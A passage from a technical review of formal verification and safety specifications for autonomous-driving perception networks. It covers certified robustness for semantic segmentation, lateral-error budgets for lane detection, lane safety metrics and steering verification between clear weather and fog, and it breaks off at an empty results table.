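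In *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) show a similar reversal with two images from the Cityscapes driving dataset. A network labelled 86% of the pixels correctly in one image and 84% in the other, but their safety check flagged only the first as unsafe. Two images can't establish how often this happens, but the geometry of the example scene gives good reason to expect more such cases.

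### Each pixel separately or all pixels together

In a deterministic proof, the verifier can check pixels one at a time or all together with the same result. If each of the pedestrian's 950 pixels keeps its class in every image of the set, then all 950 keep their classes together. But if some pixels are unstable, different pixels may change in different images, so the number of unstable pixels can far exceed the number that change in any one image.

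Massena and colleagues use this to get better guarantees. They train a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that changing the image by a length $\epsilon$ (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes) moves the complete list of output scores by at most $L\epsilon$. All pixels share that budget. If $M_i$ is the gap between the two highest scores at pixel $i$, closing it costs least when one score falls by $M_i/2$ and the other rises by $M_i/2$, a total length of $M_i/\sqrt{2}$. In terms of the input, the cost is at least

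$$R_i = \frac{M_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by $R_i$, smallest first, and finds the largest number $n$ of pixels for which $R_1^2 + \dots + R_n^2 \le \epsilon^2$.

Suppose that $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and every pixel of the pedestrian has a gap of 0.02. Each $R_i$ is then 0.014, which is below 0.1, so this method can't show that any single pixel is stable. But each pixel that changes class uses at least 0.0002 of the squared budget of 0.01, so at most 50 pixels can change together. The joint guarantee is therefore that at least 900 of the 950 pixels, or about 95%, keep their class in every image, even though the "share of stable pixels" for the pedestrian would be 0%.

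On Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Massena and colleagues certify that on average at least 81.8% of pixels keep the correct class under a disturbance of length $\epsilon = 0.1$. Computing the labels and the certificate takes about 0.1 s, fast enough to run in a car. However, the disturbance is small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, spreading it over the example pedestrian changes each colour value by about half a grey level. The method also requires a specially trained network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, still lists segmentation among their recent applications.

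One of the printed formulas is unsafe to copy. It calculates the disturbance needed to push accuracy below a share $\gamma$ by adding up the disturbances needed to change individual pixels' classes, starting with the pixels that are easiest to change. It includes a share $\gamma$ of the pixels when it should include $1-\gamma$. For a requirement of 90% accuracy, it would count 90% of the pixels instead of 10% and greatly overstate the safe disturbance.

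Statistical methods have a separate problem with joint guarantees. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote over the predictions for each pixel. If a class wins with a probability above $\tau$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it still wins under every disturbance of length up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program only estimates this probability from samples, so each pixel's certificate can be wrong.

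If each pixel has a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, an image with 524,288 pixels could contain over 500 wrong certificates. The simplest way to limit the chance of any wrong certificate in the image to 0.1% is to divide 0.1% by the number of pixels and use the result as the limit for each pixel. For $\tau = 0.75$, a pixel then needs 70 agreeing votes out of 70, compared with 25 out of 25 if it were certified alone. Fischer and colleagues use a somewhat less strict correction and let the program abstain on pixels that fail the test.

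In the comparison by Massena and colleagues, voting certified 83.1% of pixels as correct at a length of 0.1, slightly more than their own network, but took 62 s per image. The guarantee covers only the result of the vote, so it does not apply to a car that runs the network once per frame.

### Probabilistic bounds for large networks

Hashemi and colleagues leave the network as it is and estimate the range of its scores from samples, in four steps:

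1. They run the network on randomly disturbed copies of an image and collect the scores of all classes at all pixels. For one street scene of 720 by 960 pixels with 12 classes, that is 8.3 million numbers per copy.
2. They find a small number of directions in which these outputs vary most (principal component analysis) and enclose the samples in a convex shape along those directions.
3. For 8,000 new copies, they project the output onto the shape and measure how far each score was from its projection, scaled by that score's typical error. They keep the largest scaled error from each copy.
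4. They widen the shape by the second-largest of these 8,000 values, then read off a range for every score.

A pixel counts as stable if the score range of its original class lies entirely above the score ranges of all other classes. This comparison treats each range separately, so it loses the information in the shape about which scores move together.

The calibration step explains the strength of the guarantee. Only one of the 8,000 copies lies outside the widened range. If 0.1% of all disturbances did, the chance of seeing at most one among 8,000 would be

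$$0.999^{8000} + 8000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{7999} \approx 0.003.$$

With 99.7% confidence, the scores stay within the range for at least 99.9% of random disturbances. Each copy contributes its largest error over all scores, so in those cases every pixel labelled stable keeps its class at the same time.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Input size | Disturbances covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
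| Chest X-rays | UNet | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Eye scans | UNet | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid street scenes | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 720 × 960, colour | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 1,024 × 2,048, colour | 99% | 3.5 min |

The stated confidence is 99.7% throughout. This is conservative for Cityscapes, where the same calculation gives 99.9% with 921 calibration copies and a simpler version without the convex shape.

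The disturbances either added noise to the whole image or darkened randomly chosen bright pixels. In one CamVid image, 41,472 pixels (6%) could each darken independently in all three colours. On the same hardware, the deterministic tools α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks. The computed ranges were fairly tight. Outputs from a million random disturbances of the CamVid image filled 53% of the computed width, and only about three in a million fell outside.

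Hashemi and colleagues compare the average share of pixels left without a guarantee across 200 Cityscapes images. The middle column comes from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), who try to certify a doubtful pixel for a broader class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", before abstaining.

| Length of the disturbance | Voting | Voting with broader classes | Sampled ranges |
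|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

The last column looks far better mainly because the sampled ranges only have to cover disturbances drawn uniformly at random, while the two voting methods cover every disturbance up to the given length, including the worst. In an image with 6.3 million colour values, a random disturbance of length 0.82 changes a typical value by less than a tenth of a grey level. An attacker or an unlucky reflection could concentrate a disturbance of the same length on the example pedestrian and change each value there by about 4 grey levels. Hashemi and colleagues state that they assume a distribution and leave the worst-case version to future work.

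The 0.064% of pixels that are doubtful could include a whole pedestrian. HRNetV2's output is 256 by 512 pixels, so 0.064% of it is 84 pixels, and the pedestrian at 30 m covers about 59 at that resolution. The doubtful pixels probably lie along the borders of objects, but we can't confirm that from the percentage alone.

### Properties closer to braking

Pal and colleagues observe that a cluster of pixels, rather than a single pixel, determines what the system takes to be an object. The requirement should therefore apply to regions, and the choice of regions depends on the system that uses the labels. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) take this approach for aircraft landing. They analyse segmentation networks together with the task the networks support, which is estimating the aircraft's position and orientation.

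For driving, Cheng and colleagues propose a check in three steps. It ignores errors outside a critical region in front of the car. It also ignores a wrong label on an object's border if the label belongs to a neighbouring pixel, because the planner keeps a safety buffer anyway. Then it slides square windows over the image and reports "unsafe" if wrong labels fill at least a share $\alpha$ of any window. With $e_i(x) = 1$ for an error that remains after the first two steps, the condition for every window $W$ at least $k$ pixels wide is

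$$\sum_{i \in W} e_i(x) < \alpha\,|W|.$$

The program must also test larger windows, because errors that fill at most 1/4 of every 2-by-2 window can still fill 4/9 of a 3-by-3 window. Cheng and colleagues apply the check to single test images and omit the formulas for disturbed images. A verifier could handle a whole input set by counting every pixel it has not proved correct as an error, which is safe but may overcount errors.

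Their settings, $k = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, would not suit the example camera on a slippery road. A pedestrian at 55 m is about 9 pixels wide and 31 tall. If all of those pixels change class to road, they fill only 45% of a 20-by-20 window, so the check returns "safe". They would fill 70% of a window 10 pixels wide and 40 tall, the proportions Cheng and colleagues suggest for pedestrians.

The most direct requirement for braking is that no obstacle pixel in the car's path becomes road. Let $O$ be the set of true obstacle pixels, $Z$ the part of the image that shows the path, and

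$$m_i(x) = \max_{k \neq \text{road}} s_{i,k}(x) - s_{i,\text{road}}(x)$$

the lead of the best other class over "road". The property, constructed for the example scene, is

$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall i \in O \cap Z:\quad m_i(x) > 0.$$

This property is weaker than stability, since a pedestrian pixel may become "rider" or "building". It is also easy to write for a verifier, with one case per pixel. But a pixel on the border of $O$ can cover both trouser leg and asphalt, and one such pixel is enough to make the proof fail. Shrinking $O$ by one pixel on each side removes most of these border pixels and leaves about 825 of the 950 pixels.

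Allowing some losses avoids the border problem in another way. A minimum share $\rho$ of each object has to keep a label other than road:

$$\forall x \in X:\quad \big|\{\, i \in O : m_i(x) > 0 \,\}\big| \ge \rho\,|O|.$$

Massena and colleagues certify a similar measure, the share of an object's pixels that the network misses. For polyps in bowel images, their worst-case miss rate at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 61%, so the guarantee covers only 39% of the polyp's pixels. Counting only changes to "road" adapts the measure to driving and gives a lower miss rate, because a pixel that switches between two obstacle classes no longer counts as missed.

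Written as a list of cases, this property is hopeless. For $\rho = 0.88$, the denial has to name every way of losing 115 pixels out of 950, which gives more than $10^{150}$ cases. Extra layers can replace the list with a stricter condition:

$$\sum_{i \in O} \min\!\Big(1,\ \max\!\big(0,\ m_i(x)/\delta\big)\Big) \ge \rho\,|O|.$$

Each term is at most 1 and is positive only if the pixel isn't labelled road, so the sum never exceeds the true count. A smaller $\delta$ brings the sum closer to that count but makes the function steeper and harder to bound.

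The share still doesn't depend on which pixels the object loses. Losing 12% of the pedestrian's pixels is harmless if they are scattered, but adds 5 m to the estimated distance if they are all at the feet.

A free-space property deals with this directly. Many planners scan each column of the image upwards from the bottom and treat the first pixel that isn't road as the end of the free space. For an obstacle at distance $d$ that occupies the columns $U$, the boundary may lie at most 5 m too far away. With $v$ as the number of pixels below the horizon, this means

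$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall u \in U\;\;\exists\, v \ge \frac{1{,}500}{d+5}:\quad m_{u,v}(x) > 0.$$

For the pedestrian at 30 m, it is enough that at least one of the lowest eight pixels in each column keeps a label other than "road". This property, also constructed for the example scene, follows from the hazard analysis and is the easiest to negate. A counterexample needs one column in which "road" scores higher than every other class at all eight pixels, so there are 17 cases, one per column, each a conjunction of linear inequalities. If the planner ignores isolated pixels, the property must be stronger and require several neighbouring pixels per column to keep a non-road label, which again increases the number of cases.

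The last property allows confusions that lead to the same driving response. The classes are divided into groups, and $G_i$ is the group that contains the true class of pixel $i$:

$$\forall x \in X\;\;\forall i:\quad \max_{k \in G_i} s_{i,k}(x) > \max_{k \notin G_i} s_{i,k}(x).$$

If a pixel's score is between 2.0 and 2.6 for "pedestrian", between 1.9 and 2.7 for "rider" and at most 1.0 for every other class, its class is not stable because it can switch between pedestrian and rider, but the group containing both is stable. Anani and colleagues use broader classes in a similar way. *IDD-AW* (2023), a dataset of driving in bad weather, also uses a class hierarchy, but for a test score that penalises mistakes on safety-critical classes according to how the classes are related. Neither hierarchy groups classes by how the car should respond to them. The right groups also depend on location, since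 the class matters for a pedestrian at the kerb but not for one already in the lane.

| Property for the pedestrian at 30 m | Cases in the denial | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel keeps its class | 17,100 | Standard definition |
| No pixel becomes road | 950 | Constructed for the example scene |
| At least 88% of pixels do not become road | More than $10^{150}$, or one with extra layers | Adapted from Massena and colleagues |
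| Free space ends at most 5 m too far away | 17 | Constructed for the example scene |
| Every pixel keeps its response group | 950 for each class outside the group | Constructed, using the idea of broader classes in Anani and colleagues |

As with boxes, the specification also needs a limit on false alarms, because a network that labels the whole image "building" satisfies the second, third and fourth properties. The network must therefore still label the empty road in $Z$ as road. The original definition of a stable pixel, with the true class as the reference, is the right condition for those pixels. If the planner brakes for any blocked column, one false obstacle pixel can stop the car, so the condition has to hold for every pixel of empty road within stopping distance, unless the planner filters out small patches first.

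## Bounding the lateral error of an estimated lane

A car uses free space to avoid collisions, but it also needs a lane to follow. Its steering controller works in metres, so a specification for a lane network has to limit the lateral error, which is the sideways distance in metres between the estimated and true lane centres. The tolerance depends on the widths of the lane and the car, because the error must not cause the car to leave its lane.

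### From four output formats to metres

Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, sort lane networks into four types by their output. All four types describe lines in the image, so ordinary code has to project them onto the road. For the example camera, a road point $u$ pixels to the right of the image centre and $v$ pixels below the horizon is $1{,}500/v$ metres ahead and

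$$X = \frac{1.5\,u}{v}$$

metres to the right. Within one image row $v$ is constant, so this step only multiplies $u$ by a number, and a verifier can include it at almost no cost. The steps before it differ more:

| Format | What the network outputs | Steps before the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask | For each pixel, a probability that it lies on a line | Collect the marked pixels and fit a curve |
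| One point per row | For each row, a score for every horizontal position | Take the highest-scoring position |
| Curve coefficients | The numbers of a polynomial | Evaluate the polynomial at chosen rows |
| Anchor offsets | Scores for many preset straight lines, and sideways offsets from each | Pick a line and add its offsets |

Curve coefficients are the easiest to verify. At a fixed row, the lane's lateral position is a sum of the coefficients multiplied by constants, so a limit in metres is a linear inequality on the raw output. As with box edges, the verifier should bound that sum rather than each coefficient separately. Anchor offsets are just as simple once the anchor is known, but noise can change which anchor scores highest, so each anchor that could score highest needs its own check. If the network selects one point per row by scoring candidate positions, the result is acceptable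 when some position within the tolerance outscores every position outside it, as with the class groups in segmentation.

Masks are the most awkward, because the set of marked pixels changes with the image. One way round this is to use the average position in each row, weighted by the probabilities $p_i$. As with IoU, multiplying by the positive denominator removes the division:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i u_i}{\sum_i p_i} \le u_{\max} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_i p_i\,(u_i - u_{\max}) \le 0.$$

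The right-hand side is linear in the probabilities. The proof then holds only for a car whose software really uses this average.

Errors in the camera's pitch and yaw affect the estimated lane differently. If the pitch is off by 0.4 degrees, the horizon shifts by 7 pixels, and a line 1.75 m to the right at 40 m ahead appears to be 1.47 m or 2.15 m to the right, depending on the direction of the error. If the car is centred, the left line moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the lane centre doesn't shift. A yaw error of 1 degree is worse because it moves both lines the same way, shifting the lane centre by 0.17 m at 10 m ahead and 0.70 m at 40 m.

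The best-known lane benchmark, from the 2017 TuSimple challenge, measures error in pixels rather than metres. Its accuracy is the share of sampled rows in which the predicted point lies within 20 pixels of the label, and a line counts as found if its accuracy exceeds 0.85. In the example camera, 20 pixels correspond to 0.2 m at 10 m and 0.8 m at 40 m. The 0.85 threshold also allows errors of any size in 15% of the rows. If the rows are evenly spaced over the 540 pixels between the horizon and the bottom of the image, the top 15% cover all of the road beyond 18.5 m, so a predicted line could leave the road after that distance and still count as found.

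### The lane budget

A centred car has half of the unused lane width on each side. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, work this out for a simulated Tesla Model 3, which is 2.164 m wide with its mirrors, in a lane of 3.5 m:

$$B = \frac{w_{\text{lane}} - w_{\text{car}}}{2} = \frac{3.5 - 2.164}{2} = 0.668 \text{ m}.$$

An error of 20 pixels uses up this lane budget at 33 m.

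Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *LSM*, use the same formula for a lane safety score, but treat the estimate as unsafe once the error reaches 80% of the budget, which is 0.53 m here. For a vehicle of the maximum legal width of 2.55 m, they also quote tolerances for German roads of 0.70 m in towns, 0.95 m on rural roads and 1.20 m on motorways. These tolerances need checking before reuse, because a 2.55 m lorry in a 3.75 m motorway lane has 1.20 m of free width in total, or only 0.60 m on each side.

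The lateral error budget must cover the controller's errors as well as perception's, but a good controller needs very little of it. In the numerical simulations in *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026), the car strayed at most 2.4 cm from the lane centre at 20 m/s. Such a controller removes any steady offset from the *measured* lane centre, so if the network places that centre 0.3 m too far left, the car will settle 0.3 m too far left.

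### Offset, heading and curvature in one condition

A limit on the offset beside the car is not enough, because a heading error in the estimate takes the car further off centre as it drives. Suppose the estimated centre is exactly right at the bumper but points 1 degree to the left. After 16.5 m, a car that follows it is $16.5 \times \tan 1° \approx 0.29$ m off, which is 43% of the budget. The 16.5 m comes from the study by Ghalan and colleagues, where a steering error lasts 1.85 s at 8.94 m/s before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. At 50 km/h, the car covers 25.7 m in the same time, and the same heading error adds 0.45 m.

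An error in curvature grows with the square of the distance. If $\Delta y$, $\Delta\psi$ and $\Delta\kappa$ are the errors in offset, heading and curvature, the estimated centre at distance $z$ is wrong by about

$$e(z) = \Delta y + z\,\Delta\psi + \tfrac{1}{2} z^2\,\Delta\kappa, \qquad\text{and the requirement is}\qquad |e(z)| \le B \;\text{ for all } 0 \le z \le 16.5 \text{ m}.$$

The table shows why these errors need a joint limit:

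| Offset error | Heading error | Curvature error | Error at 16.5 m | Within 0.668 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0.50 m | Yes |
| 0.5 m | 1° | 0 | 0.79 m | No |
| 0.5 m | −1° | 0 | 0.21 m | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 1° | 0.002 per metre | 0.76 m | No |

The curvature error in the last row is equivalent to mistaking a straight road for a bend with a radius of 500 m. None of the errors in that row would exceed the budget on its own.

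For a given $z$ the condition is linear in the three errors, so the verifier can check it at a few distances. Between two checked distances $h$ metres apart, the error can exceed the larger of the two checked values by at most $|\Delta\kappa|\,h^2/8$. With checks at 0, 5.5, 11 and 16.5 m and a curvature error of at most 0.01 per metre, that is under 4 cm, which the engineer can subtract from the error budget. If the network outputs points, the engineer can limit the lateral error directly in the image rows that show the road at these distances, without computing heading or curvature. The rows for 5.5, 11 and 16.5 m are 273, 136 and 91 pixels below the horizon. The road beside the bumper, at 0 m, is outside the image, so the position there has to come from extending the line backwards.

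Lee's vehicle model also uses offset, heading and curvature together. The network supplies the offset and heading, and the curvature enters the equations as a disturbance that pushes the car sideways and turns it. Because the car has only one steering angle, the controller can hold only the offset or the heading at its target without a steady error, and Lee chooses the offset.

Another way to combine them is to look at what the controller does with them. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, study a car that finds lane pixels with a network called LaneNet, fits a curve, projects it to a view from above and reads off the offset $d$ and the heading difference $\psi$. Its controller steers by

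$$\delta = \psi + \arctan\!\left(\frac{K d}{v}\right),$$

where $v$ is the speed and $K$ a constant, up to a maximum angle. Two perception errors that leave this sum unchanged have no effect on the steering. With $K = 1$ per second and a speed of 8.94 m/s, an offset error of 0.3 m changes the sum by 1.9 degrees, and an opposite heading error of 1.9 degrees cancels it.

For each part of the state space, Hsieh and colleagues compute how far LaneNet's output may lie from its typical value before the car's tracking error could grow. They then sample LaneNet's outputs to see how often they stay within that distance, which in some conditions was more than 90% of the time. The proof assumes that the outputs always stay within it, and sampling can't establish that they do. The analysis also covers only straight roads, and counts the car as unsafe only once the centre of its front axle is more than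 2 m from the lane centre. Since the lane is 4 m wide, half the car has crossed the line by then.

Cheng and colleagues verified that the Audi network never suggests "far left" on a right-hand bend, but this condition rules out only errors much larger than any of these.

### Missing and swapped lines

The lane centre is usually computed from two lines, so the specification has to cover images in which the network finds only one of them or picks the wrong one. Sato and Chen describe a case in which the network misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the left line of the next lane, which the software then uses as the left boundary of the car's lane. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the car is centred, the lines used are 5.25 m to the left and 1.75 m to the right, so the estimated centre is 1.75 m to the left, on the line the network missed. Benchmark accuracy counts both lines equally,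 so missing the near line lowers the score no more than missing the far line, which would have been harmless.

A run-time monitor has no ground truth, so it must detect this error from the lines themselves. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a certificate that checks the left and right lines as a pair, for example for parallelism, and then looks for matching markings in the image. In the example above, the two lines are parallel and both exist on the road, so only a check on the lane width (7 m) would expose the error. If both lines come from the neighbouring lane, the width is also correct, and the monitor has to check that one line is to the left of the car and the other to the right.

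A specification with ground truth needs none of these checks, because an error of 1.75 m breaks the budget anyway. But it does have to require that both lines exist. With $l(z)$ and $r(z)$ for the estimated left and right lines, $s_l$ and $s_r$ for their scores, $\theta$ for the threshold and $c^*(z)$ for the true centre, the property is

$$\forall x \in X:\quad s_l \ge \theta \;\wedge\; s_r \ge \theta \;\wedge\; \left|\frac{l(z)+r(z)}{2} - c^*(z)\right| \le B \;\text{ at each checked distance } z.$$

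A network that swaps the left and right lines still satisfies the property, since their average is the same. If the planner uses the lines separately, the property must also include $l(z) < r(z)$.

Requiring both lines is stricter than some cars need. A planner could compute the centre from a single line and an assumed lane width. If it assumes a width of 3.5 m and the lane is 3.25 m wide, the centre is off by 0.125 m. The specification can allow this as an alternative, with a separate limit on the error of a centre computed from one line. Each alternative adds cases to the negated property, but far fewer than the hundreds of candidates from an object detector would add.

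### Two safety scores for lane detectors

The lane safety metric (LSM) of Gamerdinger and colleagues grades a lane estimate from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the detector finds only one line. Otherwise it depends on two tests:

- **Range.** Both lines must reach at least $1.1\,(v_0 t + v_0^2/2a)$, the braking distance from speed $v_0$ with delay $t$ and deceleration $a$, plus 10%. If they don't, the score depends on how fast the car would still be going at the end of the shorter line.
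- **Lateral error.** The score falls from 1 to 0.8 as the error of the centre line grows to 80% of the lane budget. Beyond that, it depends on what lies next to the lane and how severe a collision there would be.

The lower result counts. A lateral error matters only if it persists for the distance the car covers during the delay, so single outliers don't ruin the score. In the example scene, the delay is 0.5 s and the distance is 6.9 m.

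Three constructed cases show how the LSM differs from precision and recall. In the first, a detector on a car travelling at 100 km/h finds one line for 60 m and the other for only 30 m. Its precision is about 100% and its recall 75%, but the LSM is 0 because the car would only have slowed to 65 km/h where the shorter line ends. In the second, one detected line bends onto a pavement for 10 m. Precision is 83% and recall about 100%, but the LSM is again 0. In the third, both detected lines are slightly misplaced, so precision and recall are close to 0, but the LSM is 0.95 because the lane centre is nearly right.

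Gamerdinger and colleagues also ran two real detectors in the CARLA simulator. On one motorway, UFLD had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.59 and an average LSM of 0.93. On a rural road, LaneATT had a similar F1 score of 0.56 but an LSM of 0.13. The two metrics disagree partly because the F1 calculation counted a point as correct only if its error was within 0.10 m, so UFLD's motorway error of about 0.30 m made most points wrong. With a threshold closer to the lane budget, F1 would probably have agreed with the LSM more often.

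*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines the lane score with a score for object detection. It also replaces the persistent lateral error with the average error along the whole lane, which weakens the test. Suppose a detector sees 50 m of lane and is exactly right except for a 7 m stretch, where its centre line is shifted 3.5 m sideways into the next lane. The average error is 0.49 m, below the limit of 0.53 m, so the lateral test passes. The LSM would catch this error because it extends over more than 6.9 m.

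The combined score gives more weight to the worse of its two parts, although a complete lane failure with perfect object detection still gets 0.13 before any correction. The score falls further if the detector misses an object inside the wrongly estimated lane. This interaction is useful in a safety case because a car that drifts towards an undetected cyclist is in more danger than it would be from either error alone. On 4,995 frames from simulated accidents, the average lane F1 was 0.87 and the average lane safety score was 0.54. The detections came from simulated sensor models with random errors, so these numbers illustrate the metric but are weak evidence about any real detector.

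The useful parts of the LSM for a formal specification are the required range and the limit of 80% of the budget at every point, because both are short lists of inequalities. The severity levels help to rank detectors, but a proof needs a single pass threshold. The persistence rule is harder to include because a counterexample must then contain a whole run of bad points, and dropping it makes the property stricter and simpler.

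### Does benchmark accuracy predict lane keeping?

Sato and Chen examined whether TuSimple scores reflect driving performance. Their study is dated, since the four models they tested (one for each output format) are from 2018 to 2021. Other researchers still cite its conclusion that higher benchmark accuracy and F1 went with worse lane keeping, but the study's own tables do not support that conclusion.

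They proposed two measures, both in metres:

- **End-to-end lateral deviation (E2E-LD)** is the largest distance between the car and the lane centre during one second of closed-loop driving. The network finds the lines, the controller of the open-source system OpenPilot steers, a motion model moves the car, and a program warps the recorded image to match the new position. This repeats for 20 frames.
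- **Per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD)** uses the network for one frame only. After that, the simulated car follows the true lane centre for a few more frames, and the measure is the largest deviation divided by the number of frames. It is cheap enough to compute during training.

Comma2k19-LD was created because no existing dataset had both lane labels and driving records. It contains 2,000 hand-labelled frames from 100 one-second clips of a public set of commuter drives. Each clip was also tested with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern 3.6 m wide and 36 m long on the road ahead, designed to push the estimated lane to one side.

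| Model | Accuracy | E2E-LD | Correlation of the two across clips | Accuracy, with patch | E2E-LD, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (mask) | 0.93 | 0.21 m | −0.65 | 0.68 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast (point per row) | 0.92 | 0.18 m | −0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet (curve) | 0.78 | 0.20 m | −0.60 | 0.59 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT (anchors) | 0.89 | 0.21 m | −0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 m |

E2E-LD is a deviation, so lower is better, and its negative correlation with accuracy means that the car stays closer to the centre in clips where accuracy is higher. F1 also correlates negatively with E2E-LD, between −0.55 and −0.60. The other tables confirm the direction, since PSLD and the plain distance between predicted and true lines are both errors and both correlate positively with E2E-LD. Sato and Chen, however, interpret the negative correlations as a sign that better accuracy may have made driving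 worse. The mix-up may come from their wording, since they call UltraFast's 0.18 m the "highest" E2E-LD when they mean the best.

Read this way, accuracy did about as well as PSLD without a patch, with correlations averaging 0.60 in strength over the four models, compared with 0.59 for PSLD. With the patch, accuracy becomes nearly useless (correlations between −0.27 and 0.08), while PSLD reaches 0.93 to 0.97. These results strongly support using a driving measure when something bends the lines consistently to one side, but give little reason to prefer one in ordinary driving.

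The comparison between models partly supports the original complaint. Without a patch, accuracy differs by 15 points but deviation by only 3 cm. With a patch, PolyLaneNet is third in accuracy and first in lane keeping. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and the ranking changed after Sato and Chen trained all four on more clips from the same drives. SCNN then deviated least under attack (0.52 m, against 0.54 m for PolyLaneNet). Without a patch, PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 and its deviation fell from 0.20 to 0.13 m.

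One second is short for lane keeping. Sato and Chen also calibrated the projection by hand for each clip so that the car would drive straight, which removes the camera-angle errors described above. For whole planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems on two benchmarks and finds no significant correlation between a planned path's distance error and the driving score. A composite score that includes safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. A proof that bounds only the distance to the true path may be worth less than its tolerance suggests, unless the tolerance comes from the lane budget and the controller.

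### Every camera position on a simple road

All these measures are computed on a finite set of images. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, bound the error over every image a camera could take of one simple road. The road is flat and straight, with a centre line and two side lines under a black sky. Only the camera's sideways offset and its viewing angle vary. The offset ranges up to 2 m to either side, at their rough scale of 5 cm per unit, and the angle up to 60 degrees either way. A small network estimates both from a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image.

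Their program, Tiler, works in five steps:

1. It divides the offsets and angles into 960,000 cells, each 5 mm by 0.1 degrees.
2. The borders of the cell give the range of true answers, from $l$ to $u$.
3. For each pixel, it follows the ray from the camera to the road and works out which stretch of road the ray sweeps as the camera moves within the cell. This gives the darkest and brightest value the pixel can take.
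4. A solver computes the range of network outputs, from $l'$ to $u'$, over all images within those pixel ranges.
5. The error in the cell is at most $\max(u' - l,\; u - l')$.

The largest of these values is a bound for the whole set. It took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound over all positions | 0.63 m | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 0.46 m | 4.08° |

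For 99% of the positions, the proved bound on the offset error is below 0.13 m. This is a full correctness property. Even a perfect network would not have a bound of 0, because the true answer varies within each cell, but with 5 mm cells the effect is small.

Such a network may not be accurate enough to steer a car. An angle error of 7.13 degrees alone adds 2.06 m of lateral error over 16.5 m, three times the error the lane allows. The worst angle and the worst offset may belong to different cells, so an engineer should apply the joint condition in each cell instead of adding the two global bounds. It would also make sense to leave out the extreme angles, because a lane estimator won't solve the problems of a car at 60 degrees to its lane.

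The method needs an exact renderer and very few free dimensions. Serrano and colleagues' *Generate and Verify* (2020) later replaced the exact renderer with a learned one.

### Steering between clear weather and fog

In the newest study in this area, from September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues ask whether a network that drives well on a clear day and in fog also drives well in conditions between the two. In CARLA, they trained four small networks to turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. Two drive on a highway and two on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only on clear weather and the other also on fog, night and low sun. The car drives at a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph).

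For each camera position $p$, the simulator renders a clear image and one in the bad condition. The input set contains all blends of the two:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The camera doesn't move between the two images, so the lane position and the correct steering are the same in every blend. This avoids the double exposures that blending causes when an object moves. However, a blend only approximates real conditions. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, so no single density of fog matches a half-strength blend at every distance, and a blend of day and night shows headlights at half power.

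An earlier attempt used a physical formula for fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the rendered fog. Images that look similar to a person can therefore affect the network differently, and the same doubt applies to the blends until somebody renders the intermediate conditions and drives in them.

**The tolerance.** A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ turns the car steadily away from its path. With wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$, the sideways error after $T$ seconds is $v^2T^2\Delta\delta/(2L)$. Setting this equal to the lane budget gives

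$$\delta_{\text{tol}} = \frac{2LB}{v^2\,T^2\,\delta_{\max}} = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2 \times 1.22} \approx 0.0120.$$

Dividing by $\delta_{\max}$ (70 degrees, or 1.22 radians) expresses the result as a fraction of full steering, the unit the network uses. Converted to an angle, the tolerance is 0.84 degrees. Everything in the formula is measured except $T = 1.85$ s, which Ghalan and colleagues fitted to the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway. They used the same value for the arterial road.

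At each position, the verifier CROWN bounds how far any blend can move the steering away from its value on the clear image. It bounds 16 slices of $s$ separately, because a single bound over the whole range would be too loose. The network passes if the average deviation over the lap stays within 0.0120, even when each position has its own worst possible $s$. This is a stability property, because it compares the steering with the network's own output on the clear image. Only driving the network can establish whether it steers well on the clear road.

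The table compares the proofs with three driven laps per case. The distances are the largest deviations from the lane centre. The table omits the clear condition, in which the property holds trivially.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
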